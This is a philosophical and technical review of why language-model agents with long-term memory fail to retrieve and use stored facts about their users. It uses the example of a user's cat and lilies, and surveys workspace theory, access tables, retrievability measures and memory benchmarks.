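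This suggests a mapping onto Dehaene and Naccache's three sets that fits better than treating the whole window as the workspace. The contents of the J-space, which the model is currently reasoning with, correspond to $I_3$. The rest of the window is more like $I_2$, because the model could bring it into the J-space by attending to it. The correspondence is loose, since human working memory fades within seconds and the text in the window doesn't. Still, on this mapping, the cat record has to get from the store to the window and then from the window to the J-space.

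The second step is also a search. Attention compares a vector computed at the current token, called a query, with vectors computed at earlier tokens. But these vectors come from inside the language model, where its general knowledge can influence them. When the model processes a question about lilies, it may well activate something about poison or pets, which could then match the line about the cat. An ordinary retriever has only the embeddings to compare. If this is right, it would explain why the model can often connect two texts easily once both are in its context window, even when the search of the store misses the connection. Nobody seems to have tested this with lilies, though the J-lens would make that fairly easy.

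The researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, over a band of layers. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the model still spoke fluently and could pull facts out of passages about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. Going from "owns a cat" to "shouldn't have lilies" takes a little multi-step reasoning. So if the cat stayed outside the J-space, a model could perhaps answer a direct question about the user's pets from a line that it could not use in an answer about flowers.

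However, the researchers deliberately spared any word the model was already likely to say next, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning and leave its reports alone. This may be part of why the model could still pull facts out of a passage. The J-lens also finds only concepts whose name is a single token. "Cat" presumably qualifies, but many facts about a user don't, so their absence from the J-lens's list would not prove that the model had failed to take them up.

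Gurnee and colleagues also describe a finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that a model can hold the same fact about a person in two formats, depending on whether the person is the current topic or came up earlier. The model could use only the current-topic format to answer explicit questions about the fact. A record can therefore be in the context window, and even be represented inside the model, when the model cannot yet report it.

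Agents can get around the limits of the J-space by writing out their reasoning. Removing the J-space damaged Claude's arithmetic much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. An agent that writes "the user has a cat" before recommending any flowers places the fact beside the question and leaves a record that it accessed the fact, which other people can check.

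### A workspace in the program around the model

So far the question has been about the language model's access to a record, but one could consider the whole agent's access instead. If the context window were the agent's workspace, any record that entered the window would also enter the workspace, so entering the window might be enough for access after all.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the most developed account of an agent along these lines. They ask what global workspace theory would require of a conscious machine, and arrive at four conditions:

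1. The system contains modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules produce representations that compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace. Both the modules' activity and the state of the workspace influence which ones get in.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them more coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

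They are mainly interested in experience, but they regard it as uncontroversial that a system meeting these conditions would have access consciousness. They arrived at these conditions partly by asking what a workspace is useful for, and partly by imagining a conscious system that lacked some proposed feature. They argue that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, so a workspace need not be small. On their account, the size of a million-token context window therefore doesn't rule it out as a workspace.

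Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then apply the conditions to the Smallville agents built by Park and colleagues. They call the agents' retrieval rule an information bottleneck "of sorts", since it limits how much of the memory stream reaches the language model. However, they identify the memory stream, not the context window, as the part that resembles a workspace, because it holds the agent's observations, beliefs and plans, and the agent revises them there. The bottleneck is therefore in the wrong place, since it restricts what leaves the memory stream, while everything the agent perceives gets in. The agents also have no clear set of parallel modules, because a single stream handles perception, belief, desire and planning. They conclude that these agents are probably not conscious.

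They think the repair would be easy. They describe an agent with separate modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. At intervals, a "competition function" selects, say, 50 items to enter the workspace. Ten are the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans with the highest combined scores for importance, recency and relevance to the situation. This scoring is similar to the Smallville rule.

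One can object that this isn't a competition. According to the theory, active processors in the brain strengthen some signals and suppress others. Database records are passive, and a retriever only scores and sorts them. In the proposed design, perceptions also never compete with beliefs for their ten reserved places.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that they have described the competition in terms of its function. On their view, it matters that places in the workspace are scarce, and that the modules' own assessments of importance and the current situation both help determine which contents get them. They deny that a workspace needs the sudden ignition found in brains, because a system could act coherently and process information efficiently without it. This reply seems fair for their redesigned agent, in which separate modules rate their own contents. It is much weaker for an ordinary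 agent with one store and one retriever, which has no competing modules.

The redesign wouldn't help much in the cat example either. If relevance meant similarity between embeddings, as it does in Smallville, the record of the cat would be unlikely to get one of the forty places when the user asked about lilies. A language model that judged the relevance of each belief by reading it would be more likely to select the record, but it would have to read the whole store.

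Their account doesn't make presence in the workspace sufficient either, since they say in a note that a representation is conscious if and only if the workspace of a conscious system is manipulating it. The second candidate therefore looks like the right meaning of "accessed", whether the system is the model or the whole agent. A stored record must enter the context window before it can be accessed in this sense, and that is the only step a retrieval query can bring about. The query "does the user keep a cat?" brings the record into the window, but the model still has to manipulate it.

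## Information that is accessible for one query and not for another

The question "does the user keep a cat?" brings the record about the cat into the context window, and the question about lilies does not. Elga and Rayo (2019) describe something similar in people in *Fragmentation and information access*. They argue that a list of the information a person has can't explain what she does unless it also specifies the conditions under which each piece is accessible to her. By "accessible" they mean "immediately available". Unlike Block, they include information that some process has to produce first, as long as it does so quickly.

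Elga and Rayo begin with the example of "reverse phone books", which listed entries by number instead of by name. Computer hackers prized these books in the early 1980s, before anyone could search for telephone numbers online. A hacker who wanted to trick information out of the person at a certain number would look up the name, call, and use the name to win the person's confidence. The ordinary phone book contained the same listings, but the hacker would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name. Elga and Rayo add that database designers know this problem well, because arranging data for one purpose often makes it less accessible for others.

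People can also recall a fact in response to one question but not another. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If somebody asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she's the person in 23-H, but if somebody asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't remember it.

Elga and Rayo also ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". Most people have to think about this, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If somebody had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "MT", they might have thought they already knew that. According to Elga and Rayo, a person who solves the puzzle learns nothing new. Information she already had becomes accessible for a new purpose, answering this question. They credit the argument to Lawrence Powers, who based a similar puzzle on the word "deny" in 1978, and they point to an example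 about factoring that Robert Stalnaker published in 1991. Stalnaker had also suggested in 1984 that one person can have several separate belief states, each of which guides her in different situations, an idea philosophers call fragmentation.

The cat record is harder to reach than the memories in these examples. Jack knows he is trying to remember a name, and the puzzle solver can check any word she thinks of against the two letters, but an agent asked about lilies has no reason to think it should look for a record about a pet.

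Jack can answer one question but not the other, so we can't say simply that he believes his neighbour in 23-H is called Beatrice Ogden, or that he doesn't, without specifying conditions. If he believed it, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he didn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo argue that we would still have to specify which memories Jack can recall under which conditions even if we said that a memory becomes a belief only when he recalls it. That proposal is similar to saying that an agent knows only what is in its context window.

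### An access table for the agent

Elga and Rayo call these elicitation conditions, meaning situations in which a person has to choose what to do or say, such as having to supply a name for a given apartment number. An access table lists elicitation conditions in one column and the information accessible under each in the other. In Jack's table, the row for questions that mention Beatrice Ogden contains her apartment number, but the row for questions that mention 23-H contains nothing relevant.

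The table below does the same for the agent, with queries as the elicitation conditions. It applies to a retriever that compares embeddings and a store that contains only one mention of the cat.

| Query | Relevant information that the search returns |
|---|---|
| "Does the user keep a cat?" | The user owns a cat. |
| "What animals live in the user's home?" | The user owns a cat. |
| "Would lilies make a good centrepiece?" | The user likes fresh flowers and is giving a dinner on Saturday. |
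| "What could make lilies dangerous for this user?" | The user likes fresh flowers. |

Strictly speaking, this table describes the retriever. The agent's situation is that a user has asked about lilies, and the query is a step that comes afterwards. If the program uses the message itself as the query, the difference doesn't matter. But a model that writes its own queries may write different ones on different occasions, so each row of the agent's own table needs a probability. If the model writes one query each time, the probability is

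$$P(m \text{ returned} \mid s) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid s)\,[\text{rank}(m,q) \le k]$$

Here $m$ is the record, $s$ is the situation, and $P(q \mid s)$ is the probability that the model writes query $q$ in that situation. The bracket equals 1 if the record ranks among the top $k$ for that query and 0 if it doesn't. If the model writes a query about pets in one out of fifty conversations about flowers, and never retrieves the record about the cat any other way, the figure for that row is 0.02.

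Conditions can also differ in what a person has to do with the information. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't say which way a slot is tilted, or turn a card to match it, but tilts the card correctly when posting it through the slot. Her table has separate rows for reporting the angle and posting the card.

Access tables don't specify how information gets to where it is needed. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh: some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that creatures with radically different minds, such as the aliens drinking in the *Star Wars* cantina, have the same information under the same condition. Because the tables don't specify a mechanism, they can also be used to compare people with language agents.

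### How finely to draw the rows

Elga and Rayo require the rows to be fine enough to account for as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, and coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of them.

If every wording of a query had its own row, "centrepiece" and "centerpiece" would belong to different rows, and the table would be little more than an accurate log of past searches, with no way to predict the result of the next one. If a single row covered all questions about the user's home, it would include questions about both the lilies and the pets. Marking the cat as accessible in that row would hide the failure on questions about the lilies, but marking it as inaccessible would be wrong for questions about pets. A more useful table might have one row for queries that mention an animal and another for queries about plants that don't.

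One can test a row by writing new queries that fit its description and checking whether they return what the table predicts. If the results vary a lot, the row needs splitting. The description can't mention the results, because a row for "queries that return the cat record" would always be right and therefore uninformative.

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, worries that any access table could be merely a complicated redescription of a person's behaviour unless something else constrains it, because some pairing of situations with information will fit whatever she does. It is hard to know what that constraint would be for people. For a language agent, the retriever supplies one, because anyone can compute the similarity between a new query and the cat record before seeing what the agent does.

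Egan also thinks that the theory misses a kind of mistake. Elga and Rayo judge a choice by whether it is the best one given the information accessible in that situation. Egan imagines that he has promised to collect his children from school but is working on his comments and not thinking about the promise. Given what he is thinking about, carrying on may be the best choice, but he ought to have been thinking about the promise. Similarly, recommending lilies is reasonable given only a record about fresh flowers and another about a dinner. An access table shows that the cat is missing from the row, but judging that it ought to be there requires a further standard.

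### From a table to a single figure

A table with hundreds of rows is unwieldy, and for some purposes one number per record is enough. Researchers who study search engines have had such a number since Azzopardi and Vinay's *Retrievability* (2008). They adapted the idea from transport planning, as they explain in a companion paper of the same year, *Accessibility in Information Retrieval*. The retrievability of a record $m$ is

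$$r(m) = \sum_{q \in Q} L(q)\, f(\text{rank}(m,q),\, k)$$

where $Q$ is a set of queries, $L(q)$ is the likelihood of query $q$, and $f$ depends on the record's rank and on the cut-off $k$. In the simplest version, $f$ is 1 if the record makes the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. *Improving Content Retrievability in Search with Controllable Query Generation* (2023) uses this version with a cut-off of 100, and weights each query by the number of users who issued it. If the weights add up to 1, $r(m)$ is the probability that a query drawn at random returns the record.

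Suppose a store has 487 records and the retriever returns five. The likelihoods and ranks below are invented, and each group of queries is treated as a single query.

| Query | Likelihood | Rank of the cat record | Rank of the record about fresh flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes and restaurants | 0.500 | 212 | 40 |
| Work and e-mail | 0.349 | 390 | 305 |
| Decorating the home | 0.150 | 61 | 2 |
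| "Does the user keep a cat?" | 0.001 | 1 | 188 |

The flower record ranks in the top five only for questions about decorating, so its retrievability is 0.150. The cat record ranks first for one question, but its retrievability is only 0.001 because hardly anyone asks that question. In a thousand searches, the agent would retrieve the flower record about 150 times and the cat record about once. According to *Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems Using Structural Equation Modelling* (2018), many search systems contain many documents like the cat record, and removing them would leave the ranked lists unchanged.

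The result depends heavily on where the likelihoods come from. Jahani and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content*, note that earlier studies simulated queries by sampling words from the documents. They argue for using real queries to find out what people actually retrieve. Words sampled from the cat record would often include "cat", which would find it easily, but the user mostly asks about dinner and work.

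A low retrievability is not always a fault, however. The telephone number of the user's emergency contact might also have a retrievability of 0.001, because the user needs it once in a thousand queries and gets it every time. The cat record is relevant even to some queries that don't ask about the cat. Suppose that, besides the direct question, four queries in a thousand concern lilies or other plants that poison cats. Then the record is relevant to five queries in a thousand and the retriever returns it for one of them, a success rate of 20 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the telephone number. This rate is more informative than retrievability, but calculating it requires someone to identify the queries to which the cat is relevant, which takes the same veterinary knowledge that the retriever lacks.

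Retrievability can also show how unequally accessible the records in a store are. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) describes the usual measure, the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every document is equally retrievable and 1 when a single document gets all the retrievals. The Smallville scoring rule would probably make a store more unequal over time, because it gives higher scores to recently retrieved records.

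### Sets of records that no query returns

Every record discussed so far can be returned by at least one query, but some combinations of records can't be returned together by any query. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which sets of records a retriever can return.

Suppose a store has $n$ records and all vectors have length 1 and $d$ dimensions. A query returns a set of $k$ records with margin $\gamma$ if every record in the set scores at least $2\gamma$ higher than every record outside it. If every possible set of $k$ records has such a query, then

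$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares the queries for two different sets of the same size. Each set contains a record that the other lacks, so the queries have to rank these two records in opposite orders, with a clear gap each time. This is possible only if the query vectors are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions can be that far apart from one another, so if there are more sets than points, some sets have no query.

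With a margin of 0.1, returning every set of ten from a million records takes at least 52 dimensions, and returning every set of a thousand takes at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most of those in web search have fewer than 1,000. An agent's memory usually holds far fewer than a million records. A store of 487 records contains about 224 billion sets of five, but the formula requires only 11 dimensions to return them all, and the smallest embeddings in *Keep It InMind* had 384. The true requirement is higher than this minimum. When Weller and colleagues let a computer adjust the vectors freely, without any text to represent, returning every pair from 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. Even so, the theorem is unlikely to matter for a store of a few hundred records.

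Every record can still be reached, because its own text would work as a query for it, but some information is harder to find in practice. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes "blind spots", entities that off-the-shelf retrievers tend to miss, and shows that simple probes can predict them.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things an imaginary person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?" Every query has exactly two right answers. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, paired in nearly every possible way.

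Although the questions are trivial, leading embedding models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the right documents into their top 100 results. When Weller and colleagues cut the collection to 46 documents, the best model still got fewer than 60 per cent of the right ones into its top two. BM25, which matches words, scored almost perfectly on the full test, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89 per cent when synonyms replaced the query words in the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when given all 46 documents and all the queries at once.

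The theorem can't explain the failures on the small version. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough to return every pair from 46 documents, and the models they tested had at least 1,024. Later work supports the view that the number of dimensions is seldom the main problem. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) worked out how many dimensions are enough to return every set of $k$ records from a store of $n$ with close to the best possible margin, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The number grows in proportion to $k \log(n/k)$. For sets of ten, going from a million records to a billion raises that number by only about 60 per cent.

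Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the query vector that best retrieved the right documents for each question. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 per cent of the right documents. The vectors that embedding models computed from the text of the questions rarely retrieved more than half, and often retrieved less than a quarter. Further training helped mostly with the questions used for training. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions often share few words with the documents that answer them, two trained models retrieved 96 and 98 per cent of the right documents for questions they had seen, but only 15 and 25 per cent for new ones.

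The cat record is in a similar position, since a good query vector exists but the user's words don't lead to it. The 95 per cent figure should be treated with caution, though, because Wikum and colleagues used the right answers to find their vectors, just as it is easy to write "does the user keep a cat?" after thinking of the cat. They also proved that learning to turn questions into good query vectors can be very hard. In a task they constructed, a small neural network could compute perfect query vectors, but a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than chance. The task is artificial, and real questions may be easier to learn from.

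Another option is to store several vectors for each document, roughly one per word, and compare them with the vectors for the words in the query. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that Weller and colleagues had suggested this as a way around the limit but had not proved that it works. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, have since described collections of queries and documents for which a single vector would need to be exponentially large, while several vectors of manageable size are enough. In Wikum and colleagues' tests on LIMIT, a trained multi-vector model recovered 99.8 per cent of the right documents for new queries, against 6.8 per cent for a single-vector model. Using several vectors might not help with the question about the lilies, because no word in it corresponds to anything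 in the record about the cat.

### Whether the information is really fragmented

Elga and Rayo describe people like Jack as having fragmented minds. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that limited access has a simpler explanation: a system can process its representations in some ways and not in others. The argument uses a machine that Stalnaker imagined. The machine takes in two whole numbers. Component A registers whether one is odd or even, and component B does the same for the other. Together, the states of A and B determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum. If somebody adds a component C that compares A with B, the machine can report whether the sum is even. The new processing step makes the information accessible, so we don't need to suppose that the machine had two separate sets of beliefs.

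The machine with all three components also has information it can never use. A still registers whether its own number is even, but the output depends only on C, which gives the same result for two even numbers as for two odd ones. A fragment in Stalnaker's sense guides behaviour in at least some situations, so A's information, which never guides the machine's behaviour, is not a fragment.

This seems right as an explanation of what happens in a language agent. The cat record is in the same database as the record about flowers, not in a separate compartment, but the scoring rule left it out. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz similarly describes human failures as failures to retrieve information from a database whose relevant part "may be poorly indexed". He calls fragmentation a crude simplification, because a person can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight.

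The processing account still needs elicitation conditions. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines a system as having access to some information, in a given condition and for the purpose of producing a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information in that condition. One could use this definition to fill in an access table. Elga and Rayo deny that the rows of such a table correspond to components of the mind. The two accounts are therefore compatible for agents, since the table shows what is accessible and when, and the retriever's scoring explains why.

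Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, fill the right-hand column of each row with a probability function over possible worlds, which are complete and consistent ways things could be. They hoped to describe people who are competent at logic but don't know everything that follows from what they know. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object to this choice because if some sentences are true in every world that a row allows, anything that follows from them is also true in all those worlds.

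Suppose a student has a few axioms and rules of inference in one row. The first conclusion that follows from them must also be in that row, where it can serve as a premise for the next conclusion, and so on through a proof of any length. The student would therefore count as knowing every theorem derivable from those axioms and rules. Bjerring and Tang call this the local omniscience problem.

Elga and Rayo could reply that the axioms and rules belong in different rows. Bjerring and Tang think this would make people too incompetent. Somebody could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not be able to conclude that it has many fountains. Elga and Rayo could also say that a row has to respect only the conclusions the person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang answer that further conclusions can be built entirely from sentences she already has in mind.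 $S_1$ and $S_2$ together imply "$S_1$ and $S_2$", and that conclusion and $S_2$ together imply "$S_2$, and $S_1$ and $S_2$". It is hard to see why she would be attending to the first conclusion but not the second.

The same problem would arise for an agent. If a search returned both "the user owns a cat" and "lilies are poisonous to cats", the row would automatically include the conclusion that lilies would endanger the user's pet, even if the model never made that inference. This is easy to avoid by filling the column with the texts that the search returned and treating any inference from them separately. Elga and Rayo's earlier paper allows for such finer-grained entries, although they prefer probabilities. Replacing the probabilities with texts would sacrifice their solution to the problem of logical omniscience, but a description of retrieval doesn't need one.

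Using texts also avoids a difficulty with missing information. Elga and Rayo describe a crossword solver who can't complete a word ending in "MT". The row for her situation gives a low probability to "dreamt" being a word with that spelling, so it must give a high probability to the opposite. Bjerring and Tang point out that she doesn't believe the opposite and just hasn't thought of the word. Elga and Rayo agree that one can't infer a person's confidence from a single row. With texts in the column, the row for lilies contains no record of a cat, which is different from containing a record that the user has no cat. An agent would be confusing the two if it searched with the question about lilies, found no mention of animals, and assured the user that the flowers were safe because there were no pets in the house.

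## Stored facts that agents fail to search for

An agent that has stored the fact about its user's cat can still fail to use it when the user asks about lilies. There are four points at which this can happen:

1. The agent issues no query, because nothing about the question suggests that its memory would help.
2. The agent issues a query, but the query doesn't resemble the record, so the record gets a low score.
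3. The query resembles the record, but other records score even higher and fill every place above the cut-off.
4. The search returns the record, and the model ignores it.

The probability that the agent uses the record is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{used}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{returned} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{returned})$$

The middle factor covers both a poor match and crowding by other records. If one factor is close to zero, improving the others hardly helps. Many tests of agent memory measure only the left-hand side, so a wrong answer could come from any of the four failures, or from the agent never having stored the fact.

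### InMind and the retrieval hypothesis

Li and colleagues designed InMind, their benchmark, to tell several of these explanations apart. It tests an assumption they call the retrieval hypothesis, which most memory systems rely on without stating. If a memory $m$ is necessary to answer a query $q$, then

$$m \in \text{Retrieve}(M; q, \theta)$$

for some suitable choice of the retriever's settings $\theta$. In other words, a relevance score that depends on the query alone is enough to find whatever the query needs. Li and colleagues point out that this would be trivially true if the retriever could run a full language model over every record in the store. They exclude that possibility because it would cost too much at scale, and take the hypothesis to be about efficient similarity scores.

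Each InMind task consists of a personal fact, a direct question that asks for it, and an indirect question whose right answer depends on the fact. In one task, the user has a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour. Another user has a pending application for residence in the United States and asks about a short trip to Canada, which could jeopardise the application. A third is preparing for a pilot's medical exam and asks about taking antihistamines.

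Li and colleagues took most of the bridges from public documents, such as allergen guidance and product recalls, so that the tasks wouldn't consist only of connections that language models readily make. Models generated 1,000 candidate tasks from excerpts of these documents. The researchers discarded 700 because the fact was too easy to match to the indirect question, by shared words or by embedding. They also removed tasks that contradicted the background conversation, and experts rejected others. Experts then added 12 tasks of their own to the remaining 113, for a total of 125.

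Because of this selection, InMind measures how well agents handle facts that a similarity search is bad at finding, not how often users need such facts. The models that wrote the candidates were told to avoid any shared content words between the fact and the indirect question, but most attempts were still too easy to match.

For each task, the researchers inserted the fact into a fixed history of 47 chat sessions, with 38 sessions of ordinary conversation after it. They then asked both the direct and the indirect question. GPT-5-mini wrote all the answers. As a control, it also answered the indirect question with the fact placed in its context. A judge model that did not see the answer checked whether each system had brought the fact into the context.

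The table gives the results in per cent. The memory systems and the simple retrieval baseline used the larger of two embeddings.

| System | Direct question right | Fact in context for the indirect question | Indirect question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in context | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Always-visible profile | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |
| Simple retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
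| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| A-RAG | 93.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 |
| xMemory | 91.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 96.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

GPT-5-mini got 84.0 per cent of the indirect questions right when it was given the fact, so it evidently had the knowledge for most of the bridges. Most of the systems answered the direct questions almost perfectly, and A-Mem got every one right, so the facts had survived in their stores. Yet no memory system got more than 14.4 per cent of the indirect questions right, and simple retrieval of conversation turns did slightly better than all six. A-Mem gave the model the fact in only 12.0 per cent of the tasks, so the model could not have applied it in more than that.

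With the smaller embedding, the six systems brought the fact into the context in only 0.8 to 5.6 per cent of cases. The simple baseline did so in one task out of 125. Li and colleagues also compared the texts using an embedding that had not been used to select the tasks, and the necessary fact was no closer to the indirect question than the background text was. With the larger embedding, every system brought the fact into the context more often. Li and colleagues suggest that this embedding had learned some of the bridges in training, which can happen only where ordinary text often mentions the two things together.

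The right-hand column probably overstates how often the systems used their memories. Simple retrieval delivered the stored fact in 8 tasks, but the judge accepted 20 answers, so at least 12 of them were produced without it. A general caution, such as a reminder that whole corn kernels can choke a toddler, may have been enough for the judge to accept an answer. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which also pairs direct questions with indirect requests, controls for this by comparing each answer with the model's answer without memory.

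The macaron task shows that a direct question can be a misleading test of an agent's memory. When the user asked about allergies, xMemory correctly recalled the tree-nut allergy and even the trail mix that had caused hives. A user checking the agent this way would have had good reason to trust it. When the user asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour. The recipe had a mango filling for the user's "mango obsession", which presumably came from a retrieved record, but the agent missed the allergy that made the recipe dangerous.

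Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits. GPT-5-mini was both answerer and judge, and may have favoured its own answers. That bias would affect the control as well as the memory systems, so it can't easily explain a 68-point gap, but it could have inflated all the scores. The benchmark also doesn't penalise over-warning. An agent that mentioned cats, children and allergies in every answer about flowers would score well, though it would be tiresome to use. With only 125 tasks, mostly about health and safety, differences of a few points between systems mean little.

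### Guessing the bridge

A-RAG plans its searches, looks for keywords as well as meanings, reads the passages it finds, and can continue for up to fifteen steps. It still answered only 4.8 per cent of the indirect questions correctly with the smaller embedding and 7.2 per cent with the larger. The extra steps gave it more chances to find the fact than a single search would, but it based each query on the user's request and what it had already found. It might search for macaron recipes, then for the user's favourite fillings, then for baking equipment, and never search for allergies.

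Li and colleagues expect even "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" to fail, because the record mentions only a cat. The query "does the user keep a cat?" works, but to write it the agent has to recall, unprompted, that lilies are poisonous to cats, and then guess that this user might have one. Li and colleagues call this hypothesising the bridge. Lilies might also be a problem for a toddler or a guest with allergies, and each possibility needs its own query.

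This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it may be too pessimistic about a strong embedding, which could place a question about danger near records of allergies and illnesses. It is more convincing as an explanation of why the control was so much easier. A model given both "owns a cat" and "lilies" only has to recognise the connection, while a model given "lilies" alone has to produce both the connection and the missing fact.

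How hard it is to think of the right search depends on the task. The danger to cats is one of the best-known facts about lilies, so a good model might well think of it. The corn question might prompt a model to search for mentions of young children. But in another InMind task, the user has accepted a job at Google and later asks whether Apple shares are a good investment. The job matters because of a possible conflict of interest, which few people would think to check for before answering. In another, a user with a cognitive impairment asks for advice on choosing a username, and nothing in that topic suggests searching for an impairment.

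A program could avoid some of the guessing by running a fixed set of searches before every answer, for allergies, medicines, pregnancies, children and pets. This would take little computation and would probably find the facts needed for many of InMind's health and safety tasks, though Li and colleagues didn't try it. It wouldn't find the job at Google unless the set also included employers.

### Facts that the store never properly held

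InMind's direct questions show that its facts were in the memory stores. In practice, though, an agent may lose a fact before any search begins, and then no query can retrieve it.

*CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on facts that users reveal without stating them. For example, a user might never mention owning a cat, but pet supplies keep appearing at the edge of their selfies and a cat meows in the background of their voice messages. The benchmark has 20 simulated users and 2,674 multiple-choice questions. Some questions depend on what a user says or shows openly, and others on recurring background cues. Most of the systems tested turned images and sounds into captions before storing them.

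| GPT-5.4-mini's source of information | Open evidence | Background cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 27.7 |
| The Smallville rule from *Generative Agents* | 56.4 | 37.2 |
| A-Mem | 74.2 | 41.6 |
| The whole captioned history | 72.4 | 37.5 |
| A clean statement of the relevant evidence | 83.4 | 78.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three kinds of question, and guessing would score about 25. Hu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is preserving and retrieving subtle cues. Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because the model did no better when it had the entire captioned history in its context. Captions can omit an object at the edge of a picture, such as the cat, and then the store has no record of it. However, people who read a text version of the history answered 82.8 per cent of the background questions correctly. If they read the same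 captions as the model, then the captions kept most of the evidence, and the model failed to notice it or to combine the scattered hints.

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the step at which a memory system fails. They divide its work into summarising a conversation, storing the summary and retrieving it later, and they built five datasets to stress different steps. For each wrong answer, a judge model examined the full contents of the store and the search results. It recorded a storage error if the fact was missing from the store, a summary error if the stored fact had lost an essential detail, and a retrieval error if the fact was stored intact but the search hadn't returned it. On a sample of 100 questions, the judge's classifications agreed with human ones 98.4 per cent of the time.

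Three of the four systems rarely failed to store a fact altogether. They lost facts mainly by summarising them badly or not retrieving them. In one case, an invented character built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The system kept the automatons and his motivation chart but lost the threshold, so the model wrongly suggested that he might tinker a little at 5 out of 10. A direct question about the character's hobbies would not reveal this error.

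Another dataset is closer to the lilies problem. It contains chains of facts, such as that a person calls her mother whenever she drinks espresso in the morning, plans a day trip after the call, packs snacks when she plans a trip, and takes photographs when she packs snacks. The question asks what she ends up doing when she drinks espresso. The last fact doesn't resemble the question, and the systems often failed to retrieve the whole chain. Unlike the fact that connects cats to lilies, the connecting facts here are all in the store, so a system that followed links between records could in principle do well. StructMem, which stores memories as a graph, did well on these chains but badly on questions that needed several separate facts, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes.

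Garg and colleagues found that returning more records helped on the questions about separate preferences but made little difference where bad summaries were the problem. Using a stronger language model to write the records didn't help much either, and sometimes made results worse because the records became wordier.

*MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) more directly measured the gap between what a memory system stores and what its search finds. The researchers had five memory systems help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits, such as a preference for blunt feedback. They then tried to reconstruct every trait, first from the whole store and then from the five records that the system's own search returned for a fixed query about that trait. Scores were around 0.6 out of 1 with the whole store and lower with the search. An agent with no memory still completed nearly all the users'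 tasks, so task success is a poor measure of what an agent has remembered.

### Records that other records crowd out

A query can fail to retrieve a record even when it matches the record well. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) had agents plan a trip over six turns of conversation. The user gave five lasting requirements early on, including a vegetarian diet, and asked for a list of them at the end. The models could see only the last four messages. Without memory tools, none of the four models, from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.5, recalled any of the requirements.

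With tools for saving and searching, the agents recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8 of the five requirements. The store kept all 244 records that the agents saved over 20 runs. But the agents could no longer see what they had saved, so they saved some requirements up to four times in different words. At the end of each run, the agent searched once and the tool returned eight records, of which two to five were duplicates. In the runs that went wrong, the duplicates pushed one or two requirements below the cut-off, which accounted for all 18 misses.

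Khan and Lipizzi attribute the misses to the agent's policy for reading its memory. The store did work as instructed, but they had set much of the policy themselves by fixing the number of results at eight and instructing the agents to search only when the user asked for earlier information. An agent could still have searched separately for food, budget and activities, but it would have needed some sign that its first list of results was incomplete.

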